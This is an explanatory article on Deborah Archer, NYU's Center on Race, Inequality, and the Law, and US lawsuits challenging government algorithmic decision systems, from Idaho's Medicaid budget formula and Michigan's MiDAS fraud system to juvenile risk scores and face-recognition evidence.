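# Deborah N. Archer and NYU's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law: Taking Algorithms to Court

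## Archer, the Center and the case for treating algorithms as a civil-rights problem

Deborah N. Archer is an American civil-rights lawyer, a professor at New York University School of Law and the president of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which defends constitutional rights in court and in politics. For about four years she helped lead the law school's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law, whose lawyers, researchers and students work against racial inequality through lawsuits, research and training. Government agencies in the United States use computer programs and formulas to set the hours of home care a disabled person receives, to rate schoolteachers and to label a teenager in juvenile court as dangerous. Insurers use them to flag claims that might be fraudulent. The Center's lawyers regard many of these programs as a civil-rights problem, and since 2018 they have worked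 with other advocates on how to challenge them in court.

Lawyers in this field call such a program an algorithmic decision system (ADS), meaning software or a formula that makes or strongly influences a decision about a person. Many of these systems are simpler than the name suggests. A spreadsheet that turns a nurse's answers on a questionnaire into a weekly number of care hours counts as an ADS.

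### Archer's place in the work

Before she worked on algorithms, Archer litigated voting-rights, employment-discrimination and school-desegregation cases at the ACLU and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil-rights law organisation, according to her NYU Law biography. She later taught at New York Law School, which is separate from NYU, and joined the NYU faculty in 2018. Dean Trevor Morrison appointed her co-faculty director of the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law from 1 February 2019, according to the Center's *Deborah Archer named co-faculty director of Center* (2019).

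She left that post between September 2022 and September 2023, the period covered by the Center's *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023), which includes a note thanking her as she departed. The Center now lists her as a faculty director emerita and Vincent Southerland as its only faculty director. Southerland, a former public defender, became the Center's first executive director in February 2017. Archer is now faculty director of NYU's Community Equity Initiative, which promotes marginalised communities' access to good schools, jobs and other routes to opportunity. She also still heads the ACLU. The ACLU of Arkansas, in *Register for "An Evening with Deborah Archer"*, billed her as the ACLU's national president for a talk in October 2026.

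The Center co-hosted its first workshop on suing over algorithms in June 2018, months before Archer joined its leadership, and its second in June 2019, four months after she joined. Neither workshop report lists her as an author or speaker.

Archer has said little publicly about algorithms. Her best-known works are a prize-winning article on highway reconstruction and the book *Dividing Lines*, on how transport infrastructure reinforces racial inequality. Two of the Center's annual letters name her and a co-director in the heading, but Anthony Thompson, the founding faculty director, signed one and Southerland signed the other. In the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law's *Annual Review 2019-2020* (2020), Thompson credited her infrastructure research with broadening the Center's analysis of the often hidden ways racism enters systems.

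Archer's clearest remarks on the subject date from December 2022, when the Center sued the insurer State Farm over its handling of Black homeowners' claims. Archer was one of the lawyers on the case. In NYU Law's *A suit filed by the Center for Race, Inequality, and the Law*, she said the Center had become "more sharply focused on challenging some of the modern tools of racial inequality" and named algorithmic bias among its concerns. She called insurers' practices, and how they perpetuate racial bias, "kind of a black box".

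### Two workshops for people who sue

The workshops were meant to help lawyers who challenged algorithms in court compare notes, which they had rarely done. Many academics had written about algorithms and fairness, but mostly within one area of law at a time. A lawyer challenging a formula used by Medicaid (the public health insurance program for people on low incomes) in Idaho and a lawyer challenging teacher scores in Houston faced similar obstacles. The vendor would not open its system, and the client could not find out why a number had changed.

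On 22 June 2018 the Center, the AI Now Institute (a research group then based at NYU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights organisation) brought such people together at NYU Law, with money from the MacArthur Foundation. In the AI Now Institute's blog post *Current Strategies for Litigating Government Use of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, the organisers explained that they had looked to the courts because evidence, expert testimony and judges' scrutiny often reveal facts about a system that nobody outside it had known.

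The guests included lawyers from the ACLU of Idaho, Legal Aid of Arkansas, the Public Defender Service for the District of Columbia, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Innocence Project, along with researchers from Columbia, Yale and Microsoft Research. Sessions covered public benefits, teacher evaluation, the role of experts, criminal risk assessment and DNA analysis; Southerland moderated the last two. The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) lists the kinds of questions the organisers put to every presenter. The organisers asked how the case had reached the presenters, why they had sued instead of organising a campaign or going to the press, and whom they had sued, where and on what legal theory. They also asked how the presenters had got information about the algorithm, whether they had hired experts before or after filing, whether their client had got what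 they asked for, and what they would do differently.

A year later AI Now and the Center held a second workshop. MacArthur funded it again, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation came as a guest. This time the report had named authors. In *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report*, Richardson, Schultz and Southerland (2019) followed up on several of the 2018 victories under the heading "You won! Now what?" Rashida Richardson worked at AI Now, Jason Schultz taught at NYU Law and held a post at AI Now, and Southerland represented both the Center and AI Now. New sessions covered defence lawyers' access to police software, the knock-on harms of wrong government decisions, and an Illinois law on biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans.

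Both reports therefore present one side's account. The published guest lists include no benefits agencies, prosecutors or companies that sell the disputed systems, and the organisers chose cases that offered lessons about winning. The reports are good evidence of how these lawsuits work, but much weaker evidence of how often government algorithms go wrong.

### The legal vocabulary

Some of the terms that recur in these cases are common to American lawsuits in general. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone harmed in the same way. If a bank overcharges a million customers by five dollars each, nobody will sue alone, but three customers can sue for all of them. Discovery is the stage when each side must hand over relevant evidence. A tenant suing over a collapsed ceiling, for example, can read the landlord's repair records. In an ADS case, discovery may be the first time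 anyone outside the agency and its supplier sees how the system works.

Suppliers and agencies often resist disclosure by invoking trade secrecy, the claim that a system's workings are confidential business property. A restaurant can use that claim to keep its sauce recipe from competitors, but the claim is harder to justify when a customer with a nut allergy asks what is in the sauce.

Procedural due process is the constitutional right to notice, reasons and a fair chance to object before the government takes away a person's benefits, job or liberty. For example, an agency that wants to stop someone's disability payments has to tell them why and let them argue that it has made a mistake. The right binds the government, so it is of little use against a private insurer.

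Private companies can be liable for disparate impact where a statute provides for it. Under this theory, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others and lacks an adequate justification, even if nobody meant to discriminate. For example, a warehouse that hires only people over five foot ten will turn away most women, and the rule is hard to defend if the shelves are low. Often the harm comes from using a proxy for race, such as a home address in a segregated city. A proxy does not mention race but tracks it so closely that using it can produce racial differences.

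Criminal lawyers also use two terms named after Supreme Court cases. A Daubert challenge is an objection that expert or scientific evidence is too unreliable for court, as when a lawyer asks a judge to exclude a lie-detector result because nobody has shown how often the machine is wrong. The Brady duty requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, such as a video held by the police that shows the defendant in another town at the time of the crime.

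### From biased records to civil-rights law

The case for treating all this as a matter of civil rights begins with data. In the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law's *Annual Report 2021-2022* (2022), Southerland warned that algorithmic tools threaten to "project the racial inequality of the past into the present". Developers build a predictive tool by finding patterns in old records, and old records preserve the habits of the people who made them. Policing is the standard example. Officers who patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily make more arrests there, and a program that learns from arrests will rate those neighbourhoods as more dangerous, whatever the underlying amount of crime. The ACLU's *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023), a letter to Vice President Kamala Harris, makes this point about predictive policing. (Archer's name appears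 on the letterhead as president; Deirdre Schifeling, the national political director, signed it.)

According to the ACLU letter, hiring software can still discriminate after its makers remove race and gender from the inputs, because the remaining data contain proxies. Participants at the 2018 workshop raised the same worry about a youth risk assessment that counted a parent's criminal record against the child. Advocates sometimes make this argument with too little care. A factor can correlate with race and still predict something real, and the presence of a proxy does not show how much harm it does. Assessing the harm requires comparing outcomes across groups and asking whether a fairer method would have worked as well, which is roughly what a court does in a disparate-impact case.

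Outsiders can seldom make that comparison because companies keep the necessary information secret. The ACLU letter describes tenant-screening programs that sort rental applicants by credit scores, court records and purchased data. It cites a 2023 federal ruling in Connecticut about an applicant whose rejection letter gave no reason except that the decision was based on a screening company's report. The ACLU of Oregon explains that plaintiffs must show statistically that an algorithm harms a protected group more than others, but a company that claims trade secrecy can withhold the material plaintiffs need. Archer's "black box" remark is about the same obstacle in insurance. Insurers do not publish their claims data, so she and her colleagues commissioned a survey of policyholders before they sued.

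Most of these lawyers conclude that a software patch will not fix problems that lie in the records, the choice of factors and the secrecy, though they do not all reach that conclusion in the same way. In its letter, the ACLU asks federal agencies to enforce existing civil-rights laws. It also calls for audits before and after deployment, a search for less discriminatory alternatives and the withdrawal of the riskiest systems. Technical experts at the 2018 workshop went further. They worried that attention to faulty algorithms was drawing advocates away from the underfunding of public services, since a formula that shares out too little money can make a political choice look like a calculation. The organisers closed by asking how to avoid "just tinkering with the algorithmic systems at the margins". By 2019 Richardson and colleagues had turned that worry into their first recommendation, which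 was to judge a lawsuit by whether it changes the agency and its programs rather than one system.

Archer's own answer is to change who designs the tools, not to reject the technology. At an ACLU summit in July 2025, she said developers need to "bring community in the loop", and she objected to treating the people with most to lose only as testers of a finished product. According to Broadband Breakfast's *ACLU Hosts Summit on Potential Pitfalls, Promises of AI* (2025), she proposed community advisory boards, participatory design and money for local groups. She also passed on a story about a foundation that kept hearing from people eager to build budgeting apps for the poor. Poor people replied that they were already experts at budgeting and wanted help stretching food benefits, or a tool to get their children reading earlier. Ijeoma Mbamalu, the ACLU's chief technology officer, who moderated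 Archer's panel at the summit, quotes her as saying that inviting diverse people into the room is not enough without the education, resources and networks to equip them for the work.

The strongest evidence against condemning all of these systems comes from Ritchie Eppink, the ACLU lawyer who brought the Idaho case. He told the 2019 workshop that automated decisions had sometimes overcome the bias of human officials and sometimes reinforced it, and had raised some people's benefits while slashing others'. Agencies defend the systems as a way to save money and treat like cases alike. The second aim is fair, given how unevenly human caseworkers can decide. The benefits and teacher cases were also not, on the whole, about race. The plaintiffs were disabled people and public employees, and they won mainly because government had given them no proper explanation. Their victories support the complaint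 about secrecy far better than they support the claims about biased data and proxies.

The Center's language has hardened over time. On an earlier web page, *Structured decision-making and technology*, it wrote of making certain that "if and when tools are deployed" they reduce racial harm. On its current page, *Race + Tech*, it pledges to "dismantle" harmful systems, while still hoping to put technology to better use. In the summer of 2024 it launched the Technology & Racial Justice Collaborative, a network of researchers, lawyers and people with direct experience of the criminal system, which tracks bills on police technology. It has also published a defence of disparate-impact law in the age of AI. This law matters a great deal to the Center's position because it doesn't require plaintiffs to prove discriminatory intent, which would be hard to prove from a scoring formula.

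### The New York task force

The Center also worked outside the courts. It held a seat on the Automated Decision Systems Task Force, which New York City set up in 2018 to study the systems its agencies used and recommend rules for them. The task force was the first city-wide body of its kind in the country. It reported in November 2019, and Mayor Bill de Blasio responded by creating the post of algorithms management and policy officer to oversee the city's use of such tools. The results were modest, because the task force could only advise and its report left the agencies' existing systems running.

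A judge has more power to make officials disclose how an algorithm works. In Idaho, state officials told the ACLU that the formula behind a sudden drop in disability support was a trade secret, but a federal court ordered them to disclose it.

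## Benefit cuts and teacher scores: winning on due process

The Idaho case, K.W. v. Armstrong, is named after one plaintiff's initials and the official who ran the state's Department of Health and Welfare. The plaintiffs were adults with developmental disabilities who qualified for institutional care but lived at home or in the community, with Medicaid paying for their support. On 1 July 2011 the department sent notices reducing their budgets. They sued in January 2012, alleging cuts of as much as 40%, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

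### Idaho's budget formula

Every year an assessor visited each person, usually spoke to a relative or guardian as well, and filled in a form of about six pages. For toileting, the assessor chose between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". The department's software converted each answer into a dollar amount.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) shows part of the budget calculation for a plaintiff identified as K.C. Her 2011–12 budget started from a fixed figure of $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94. After further additions and subtractions, the software reached a final budget, which the cost of her care could not exceed.

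The arithmetic is simple, but someone reading the result could not tell why the total had fallen since last year, or whether $3,190.68 was a sensible amount to take off for age. The Associated Press (2016) reported that officials later retreated from their trade-secrecy claim and offered the information to the 12 people then suing, on condition that they keep it confidential. The plaintiffs rejected the offer.

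Judge B. Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts, which restored about $30 million a year in support. He barred new cuts until the department wrote notices explaining them and made the documents behind the budgets available for copying. He then let the case proceed as a class action for everyone in the program, about 3,600 people, and a federal appeals court upheld the wider order in 2015, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) also required unredacted access to the budget information, including electronic records, and declared that two exemptions in Idaho's public-records law did not cover it.

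### A formula built on a fifth of the records

Disclosure gave the plaintiffs' expert something to examine, and the data turned out to be poor. The department had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 carried Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the department's systems, and some of the rest had missing or absurd entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. Staff loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733 of them, about a fifth of the original set. (Winmill put the loss at 66%, which roughly fits a count that starts after the first 1,300 had gone.)

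The department replied that the sample was still statistically significant and that the average participant did not spend the full budget. Both points may be true, but they don't help a person whose budget is too small. The department's own staff estimated that the tool gave too little to between 10% and 15% of participants, or hundreds of people. They knew the tool needed recalibrating every year but had not done it. A manager testified that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing and improving the tool during the lawsuit.

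When Idaho still let staff reconsider the software's figures, 62% of the budgets reviewed went up. People who ask for a review probably have better grounds than people who don't, so this is not an error rate for the whole program. But it suggests that human review was catching many mistakes before Idaho abolished it.

The remaining appeals process was a poor substitute. To get more money, a person had to show a "health and safety" need, a phrase nobody had defined in writing. The department gave no reasons when it refused. It also kept the assessor's scoring booklet out of hearings because a publisher owned the copyright, even though a few points in it could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them, and a service coordinator told the court that most of her clients could not read the notice.

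On 28 March 2016 Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which count as property under the Constitution. He ordered the department to plan a better tool and test it regularly, to define "health and safety", to give reasons, and to find a competent helper for each person before confirming a cut. He did not pick a formula or say how much care anyone should receive.

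### Nine years without a replacement

The two sides settled, and Winmill approved the agreement in January 2017. Idaho promised a new budget tool and aimed to have it ready within two years. Until the tool is ready, each person keeps the highest budget they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. That interim protection has been the plaintiffs' most durable gain.

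The settlement also required the department to consult the people who use the program. Richardson and colleagues report that these consultations revealed problems beyond the formula, in the services themselves and the rates paid for them. Idaho then asked for five more years. The plaintiffs' lawyers would agree only if newcomers got the same protections as existing participants, and the state refused. The Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities, which advocates for disabled people, supported the delay, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2020). Winmill eventually set a deadline of June 2022.

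Secrecy became an issue again in 2021, when the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the user's manual for the Supports Intensity Scale, the assessment Idaho had chosen. The department was willing to share it, but the publisher, a professional association, was not. In 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", as the ACLU of Idaho reported. The publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

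In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), Winmill rejected the plaintiffs' charge that the department had gambled on a secret tool. A working group that included the plaintiffs' own lawyers had reviewed the tool before the state selected it, and apparently nobody had thought to ask whether the manual could be made public. He did hold the department in civil contempt for putting off the launch without asking him for more time, after federal officials attached conditions to pandemic funding that would have meant running the old and new assessments side by side. He called part of the decision "a close call" and ordered the state to pay the class lawyers' monitoring fees for one year. He wrote that he had learned, after thirteen years on the case, that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise settlements meant to reform whole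 departments.

A court-appointed special master, Ruby Moore, now helps the parties choose a tool. In September 2025 the state had three candidates and expected to announce its choice by year's end, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. In January 2026 the state was still looking. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) described the department as "back to square one" and suggested taking back money that lawmakers had approved in 2022 for services tied to the abandoned tool.

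Lawmakers took up the idea and cut $21.8 million from payments to companies that help disabled people live independently, starting on 1 July 2026, according to the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026). Together with an earlier cut, this lowered rates by 10%. The bill's backers said that providers would still get 33% more than four years before. One provider, who had used the 2022 money to raise her staff's pay from $12 to $18 an hour, said that any further cuts would probably close her business. Such closures could leave people without care even if their budgets are protected.

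### Arkansas and Oregon

Arkansas had left home care decisions to nurses, who could recommend up to eight hours a day. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm, and the maximum for most people fell to about five hours. The plaintiffs in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) said their hours had dropped by 43% on average, according to Justia. About 4,000 out of 8,000 people faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas. Some lay in their own waste or got bedsores because nobody was there to turn them.

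The lawyers found out what was wrong only after they got the code and its documentation. The AI Now Institute reported that the model behind the software did not properly account for cerebral palsy or diabetes, and that programmers had made separate mistakes when they turned the model into code. Correcting the code alone could still have left a patient with cerebral palsy without enough care.

Judge Wendell Griffen decided the case on public notice rather than on either fault. In May 2018 he barred the algorithm because the department had not given the public proper notice of the rule that introduced it, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). State administrative law requires that notice, and an agency can satisfy the requirement by doing the paperwork. Within the week, the department got an emergency rule through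 a legislative committee. Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that Griffen held the department in contempt. The state's supreme court overturned his order, but Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have got round the ruling "by running to the legislature", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

The replacement system gave nurses back a little discretion and protected some of the most severely disabled people from cuts. Officials called it "tiering logic" instead of an "algorithm". Then about 30% of the people in the program failed their next assessment and lost their eligibility altogether. According to Richardson and colleagues, neither the eligibility rules nor the clients' conditions had changed. Losing all care is worse than losing three hours a day, so the system that followed the victory harmed these people more than the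 one it replaced.

Legal Aid went back to court, this time with a constitutional due process claim. One client, Ginger Elder, lost her place in the program on the day the department received her appeal, according to the local broadcaster KHOZ. The plaintiffs won in a federal appeals court in December 2022 (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit*, 2022). The case settled in 2023, with $460,000 for three clients and their lawyers and a promise of changes to the program (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements*, 2023).

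Oregon's case, C.S. v. Saiki, was simpler. Disability Rights Oregon sued in April 2017 over unexplained cuts and discovered that the state had written a flat 30% reduction into its assessment tool. A person whose answers justified 100 hours of help would get 70. The Idaho ruling weighed against Oregon, which had no legal defence for the reduction, so the state quickly agreed to restore everyone's hours and return to the earlier version of the tool. In 2019 the state was still developing a new one.

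### Michigan's false accusations

In Idaho and Arkansas the software decided how much help people needed. In Michigan it decided whether they were cheats or fugitives.

Barry v. Lyon concerned food assistance. Michigan compared its list of recipients with outstanding felony warrants and automatically cut off anyone who matched. Between December 2012 and January 2015 it wrongly disqualified more than 19,000 people. The notice gave only "a criminal justice disqualification" as the reason and told them to contact the police. Some assumed an old misdemeanour was the cause and did not appeal. Federal courts stopped the practice, holding that a computer match was not enough without a decision about the individual. Most class members received a lump sum of $3,120. The state had expected to spend $345,000 on the system and save almost nothing, because the federal government pays for most food benefits.

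Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency concerned MiDAS, a system that treated discrepancies in a claimant's records as evidence of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it wrongly flagged more than 40,000 people. The agency sent each of them an online questionnaire with answers already filled in. Some of those answers triggered a finding of fraud, as did failing to reply within ten days.

The penalty was four times the amount in dispute, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 faced a total bill of $5,000, including repayment. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Michigan admitted that the false accusations led to at least 1,100 bankruptcies. Some people pleaded guilty to fraud they had not committed. According to Richardson and colleagues, the state took more than $100 million from residents and had paid back $16 million by 2019.

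A lower court had dismissed the case as filed too late, but the Michigan Supreme Court revived it. In 2022 that court held that the claimants could seek money damages for the violation of their due-process rights under the state constitution, and later that year Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle. For people who had already lost wages or gone bankrupt, the damages ruling mattered more than any order to repair MiDAS, because better notices in future would have done little for them.

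### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district bought its teacher ratings from a software company, SAS. The ratings used value-added scoring, which tries to isolate a teacher's effect on test results. The software estimates from pupils' earlier scores how they should do this year, then compares that estimate with their actual results. If a class was expected to average 70 and averages 74, the teacher gets credit for the extra four points, while a shortfall counts against the teacher. The real calculation is much more complex. The obvious objection is that class size, language barriers and poverty also affect test results.

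The district first used scores to award bonuses and later to penalise teachers. When members of the Houston Federation of Teachers asked to see how the system worked, they learned that SAS owned the method. The company let the union's expert examine it only under tight restrictions, and the expert could not understand it. That helped the union's case, because teachers could not show that a score was wrong without being able to reproduce it.

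The 2018 workshop report says the teachers won the right to a trial on due process, while the 2019 report says the court ruled for them. The May 2017 opinion supports the 2018 version. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith rejected the union's other constitutional claims but refused to dismiss the one about procedural due process. He did not order SAS to disclose its trade secrets. If a public employer wanted to make high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm, he reasoned, the remedy was to overturn the employer's policy and leave the trade secret alone. The district settled before trial in October 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of value-added scores that they could not verify.

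This is a neater answer to trade secrecy than the one in Idaho. A company can keep its method confidential, but if it does, a public employer cannot use the results to fire people. This did not settle whether the scores measured teaching well.

### What due process leaves alone

Due process does little to determine how much government must give. An agency that loses in court can often comply by writing a clearer letter, holding a proper hearing and making the same cut again. Elizabeth Edwards of the National Health Law Program told the 2019 workshop that judges in several recent benefits cases had concentrated on notices and seemed reluctant to examine the tools. She added that better notices do nothing for people who receive a wrong decision and are too discouraged to appeal. Rulings in criminal cases can be even narrower. A judge in Washington, DC, excluded a youth risk score from one boy's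 case but left the tool in use for everyone else.

A broader legal argument succeeded in the Netherlands. The government used a system called SyRI to identify possible benefit and tax fraud, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods, and in 2018 the system flagged more than 1,000 people or households. Privacy groups, a trade union and two individuals challenged it. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The ruling removed SyRI's legal basis, so the government could not keep using it just by sending people better notices.

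American lawyers rarely have a privacy right that strong to use against a benefits agency. Idaho is at best a partial success by the test of structural change that Richardson and colleagues recommend. The plaintiffs kept their money and gained a say in the redesign, but they still have no new system. In MuckRock's *In case after case, courts reshape the rules around AI* (2019), Richardson explained why agencies get stuck. After spending heavily on a system and then losing in court, she said, officials often do not know how to fix it, or realise that software was the wrong answer to begin with.

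The 2019 report also recommends using lawsuits to put the people affected in front of the public. The Arkansas case best supports this advice. Ledgerwood was not a class action and could not help everyone who had lost care, so Legal Aid ran a publicity campaign alongside it. When the replacement system began removing people from the program, legislators held hearings and several called for the state to cancel the vendor's contract. The report's advice to keep track of vendors is based on what happened in Houston. After teachers' lawsuits and a change in federal law shrank the American market for value-added scores, SAS began promoting them abroad with the World Bank.

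Some of the people who won these cases questioned their own strategy. Eppink wondered whether he should have challenged all use of automation in Medicaid instead of asking for a fairer formula. That was hard to answer because the formula had mixed results in Idaho, and a ban would have cost some of his clients money.

The technical experts' worry about underfunding is harder to dismiss. States often borrow an assessment tool built on another state's past spending, and if that state spent too little, the tool repeats the shortfall in the state that borrows it. Oregon's 30% cut was a budget decision written into a program, and the state was under political pressure to save money. A lawsuit could expose and reverse the cut, but it could not make the legislature pay for more care.

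One participant in 2019 asked whether algorithms had ever been good for poor people. Another pointed to Pennsylvania's Clean Slate law, under which the state automatically seals many old arrest and misdemeanour records. The state had sealed more than 30 million.

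## Criminal courts: risk scores, DNA software and undisclosed police tools

A teenager in Washington, D.C., pleaded guilty to robbery, partly on the promise of probation, and behaved perfectly while he waited for his sentence. Before the hearing, an evaluator assessed him with the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY). It is closer to a checklist than to a computer program, in that the evaluator works through a fixed set of risk factors and arrives at a level of risk. His result was "high risk", with a recommendation of custody, and he lost the option of probation after he had already given up his right to a trial.

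His lawyers, from the city's Public Defender Service, responded with a Daubert challenge, asking the judge to exclude the assessment as bad science. The plaintiffs in the benefits cases, by contrast, had mostly demanded an explanation of their numbers.

### SAVRY's risk factors and the studies behind them

Several SAVRY factors can act as proxies for race. "Parental criminality" counts a parent's record against the child. If police arrest Black adults more often for the same conduct, their children start with a higher risk rating regardless of their own behaviour. "Community disorganization" covers living in a neighbourhood that officials consider violent or close to gang activity. Housing discrimination long restricted which neighbourhoods Black families could live in.

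Richardson and colleagues report that evaluators measured the child's own history of offending by the number of police contacts, which makes this factor less fair than it looks. If two teenagers both smoke cannabis every weekend, the one on a heavily patrolled street might have four police contacts in a year and the one in a quiet suburb none, so only the first would be recorded as having a history of offending.

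Any of these factors might still help to predict violence. A validation study tests this by following children after their assessments and checking whether those with high ratings commit more violence than those with low ones. A good study also checks whether the ratings are equally accurate for Black and white children. The defence lawyers said they had found two studies of SAVRY, one about 20 years old and the other an unpublished master's thesis that had not been peer-reviewed. Neither workshop report includes a reply from the prosecution or the tool's makers. The juvenile court had used SAVRY since 2004, but nobody challenged it until 2018. Defence lawyers at the first workshop said most of their colleagues lacked the time and expertise to try.

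The judge excluded the assessment, but the two workshop reports describe his ruling differently. In 2018 the AI Now Institute reported that he ruled SAVRY had not been validated well enough to be admissible. That reasoning should help every child the court assesses with SAVRY, because the tool would be no better validated in the next case. According to the 2019 report, however, the judge declined to extend his ruling to other juvenile cases because he knew of no other successful challenge to SAVRY.

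He then rotated off the juvenile court, and his successors went back to ordering SAVRY assessments over the defence's objections. They reasoned that they could see the same information as the evaluator and would give the result "appropriate weight". Richardson and colleagues compare this to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in State v. Loomis (2016), which let sentencing judges consider a commercial risk score as long as the score did not decide the sentence. This approach is reasonable for a witness whose reliability the judge can gauge, but it works less well for a rating whose error rate nobody has established, because the judge can't know how much weight is appropriate.

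### DNA software and the Daubert test

The 2018 workshop also looked at probabilistic genotyping, the software that laboratories use when a DNA sample is too small or too mixed for an analyst to read directly. A door handle, for example, may carry traces of four people. The software compares two explanations of the sample and reports a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of these results if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture ÷ probability of these results if it is not

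If the top figure is 0.02 and the bottom one 0.00002, the ratio is 1,000. In a city with a million possible contributors and no other evidence, the odds would still be about 1,000 to 1 against the suspect having left the DNA, so a ratio of 1,000 does not mean that the odds of guilt are 1,000 to 1.

Defence lawyers and a systems engineer told the workshop that these calculations had become too complex for most medical examiners and laboratory technicians to reproduce without the software. Regulators and accrediting bodies often test laboratories on their biology and chemistry, but the code that produces the ratio often goes untested, especially for bugs. A technician can therefore handle the sample correctly and still give the jury a wrong number, with no way to detect the error.

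The AI Now Institute's summary of the law mistakenly describes Daubert as requiring prosecutors to show that the relevant scientific communities have generally accepted a method. That is the Frye test, from 1923, which some states, including New York, still apply. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court made general acceptance one factor among several. A judge also considers whether the method has undergone testing and peer review, how often it errs and what standards control its use.

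The difference affects the workshop's strategy. Participants wanted computer scientists and software engineers to count among the communities whose acceptance matters. Under Daubert, a judge may admit DNA software that engineers have never endorsed, but defence lawyers don't need to show that a whole profession has doubts, because untested code is directly relevant to the questions about testing and error.

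### Lynch and Hickerson

The defence can bring a Daubert challenge only if it knows about the tool. Police often use software to find a suspect and then build the case on other evidence, so the software may never come up at trial. The 2019 workshop examined whether the Brady duty could require the state to disclose its use. To succeed on a Brady claim, the defence must show that the evidence favours the accused, that the state withheld it, and that it is material, meaning there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the result.

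In Lynch v. State, undercover officers in Florida bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man they knew only as "Midnight". One of them secretly photographed him with a phone. A crime analyst could not trace the nickname or the location, so she ran the photo through FACES, a face-recognition program that searched more than 33 million driver's-licence and police photos. It returned five possible matches, giving Willie Allen Lynch one star and the other four none on a rating scale of unknown reliability. The analyst chose Lynch and sent his details to the officers, who arrested him.

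Lynch's only defence was that he was the wrong man. He learned about FACES when the analyst gave a deposition before trial, but he never received the other four photos. He was sentenced to eight years. On appeal he argued that the state should have handed over the photos. The court rejected the claim on materiality, holding that he could not show that the other men looked like him and so could not show that their pictures would have changed the verdict. He needed the photos to show any resemblance. The Florida Supreme Court declined to hear the case in July 2019, although the ACLU, the Innocence Project and two other groups had urged it to.

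Kentrell Hickerson's claim failed at an earlier stage. He was serving 100 years in Louisiana for what amounted to criminal conspiracy and related charges, and his case had depended on whether he belonged to a gang. After the trial, journalists revealed that the data company Palantir had worked in New Orleans for six years with little public knowledge. The police used its Gotham software to identify people likely to commit gun violence or become victims of it, and the software graphed the connections between people.

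Hickerson asked for a new trial, arguing that the graphs might have raised doubts about his gang membership. Prosecutors replied that Gotham had played no part in his case. Hickerson disputed this, but the judge accepted the prosecutors' account and denied his request. Their reply doesn't fully answer his argument. In Kyles v. Whitley (1995), another New Orleans case, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors are responsible for favourable evidence known to the police working on a case, even if the police never passed it on. A graph showing that Hickerson had few ties to the gang could have helped him whether or not a detective had relied on it. The graph could also have shown the opposite, but his lawyers couldn't know without seeing it.

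### Arguments over opening the files

Richardson and colleagues record three reasons prosecutors give for withholding this kind of material: the defence already has the reports and sources the software drew on, trade secrecy limits what they can share, and a failure to disclose can be corrected later or would not have changed the outcome. The first reason is sound when a program only sorts documents that both sides hold, but it fails in Lynch, where the useful evidence was the program's list of other candidates. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold evidence from someone facing prison, given that a judge in Houston would not let a school district sack teachers based on a secret formula.

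Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told the workshop about "intelligence-driven prosecution", in which prosecutors' offices pool data on people they regard as drivers of crime. Such a database can contain information about a discarded suspect, a failed earlier investigation or doubts about a witness, and people in the office may not recognise it as Brady evidence.

The report therefore recommends open-file discovery, under which the defence sees the prosecution's whole file rather than depending on a prosecutor's judgment about what might help. It also calls for new discovery rules that give the defence access to algorithmic evidence and the means to contest it. Prosecutors would have to list every algorithmic tool the police used to investigate a suspect, with its purpose, data and technical specifications. Defence lawyers would get training and a standard set of requests.

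Open-file discovery would probably have given Lynch the four photos, if the police had passed them to the prosecutor. It might not have helped Hickerson, because the graphs were in a police system. A compulsory list of police tools would have helped him more, since his lawyers would have learned about Gotham before the trial rather than from the news.

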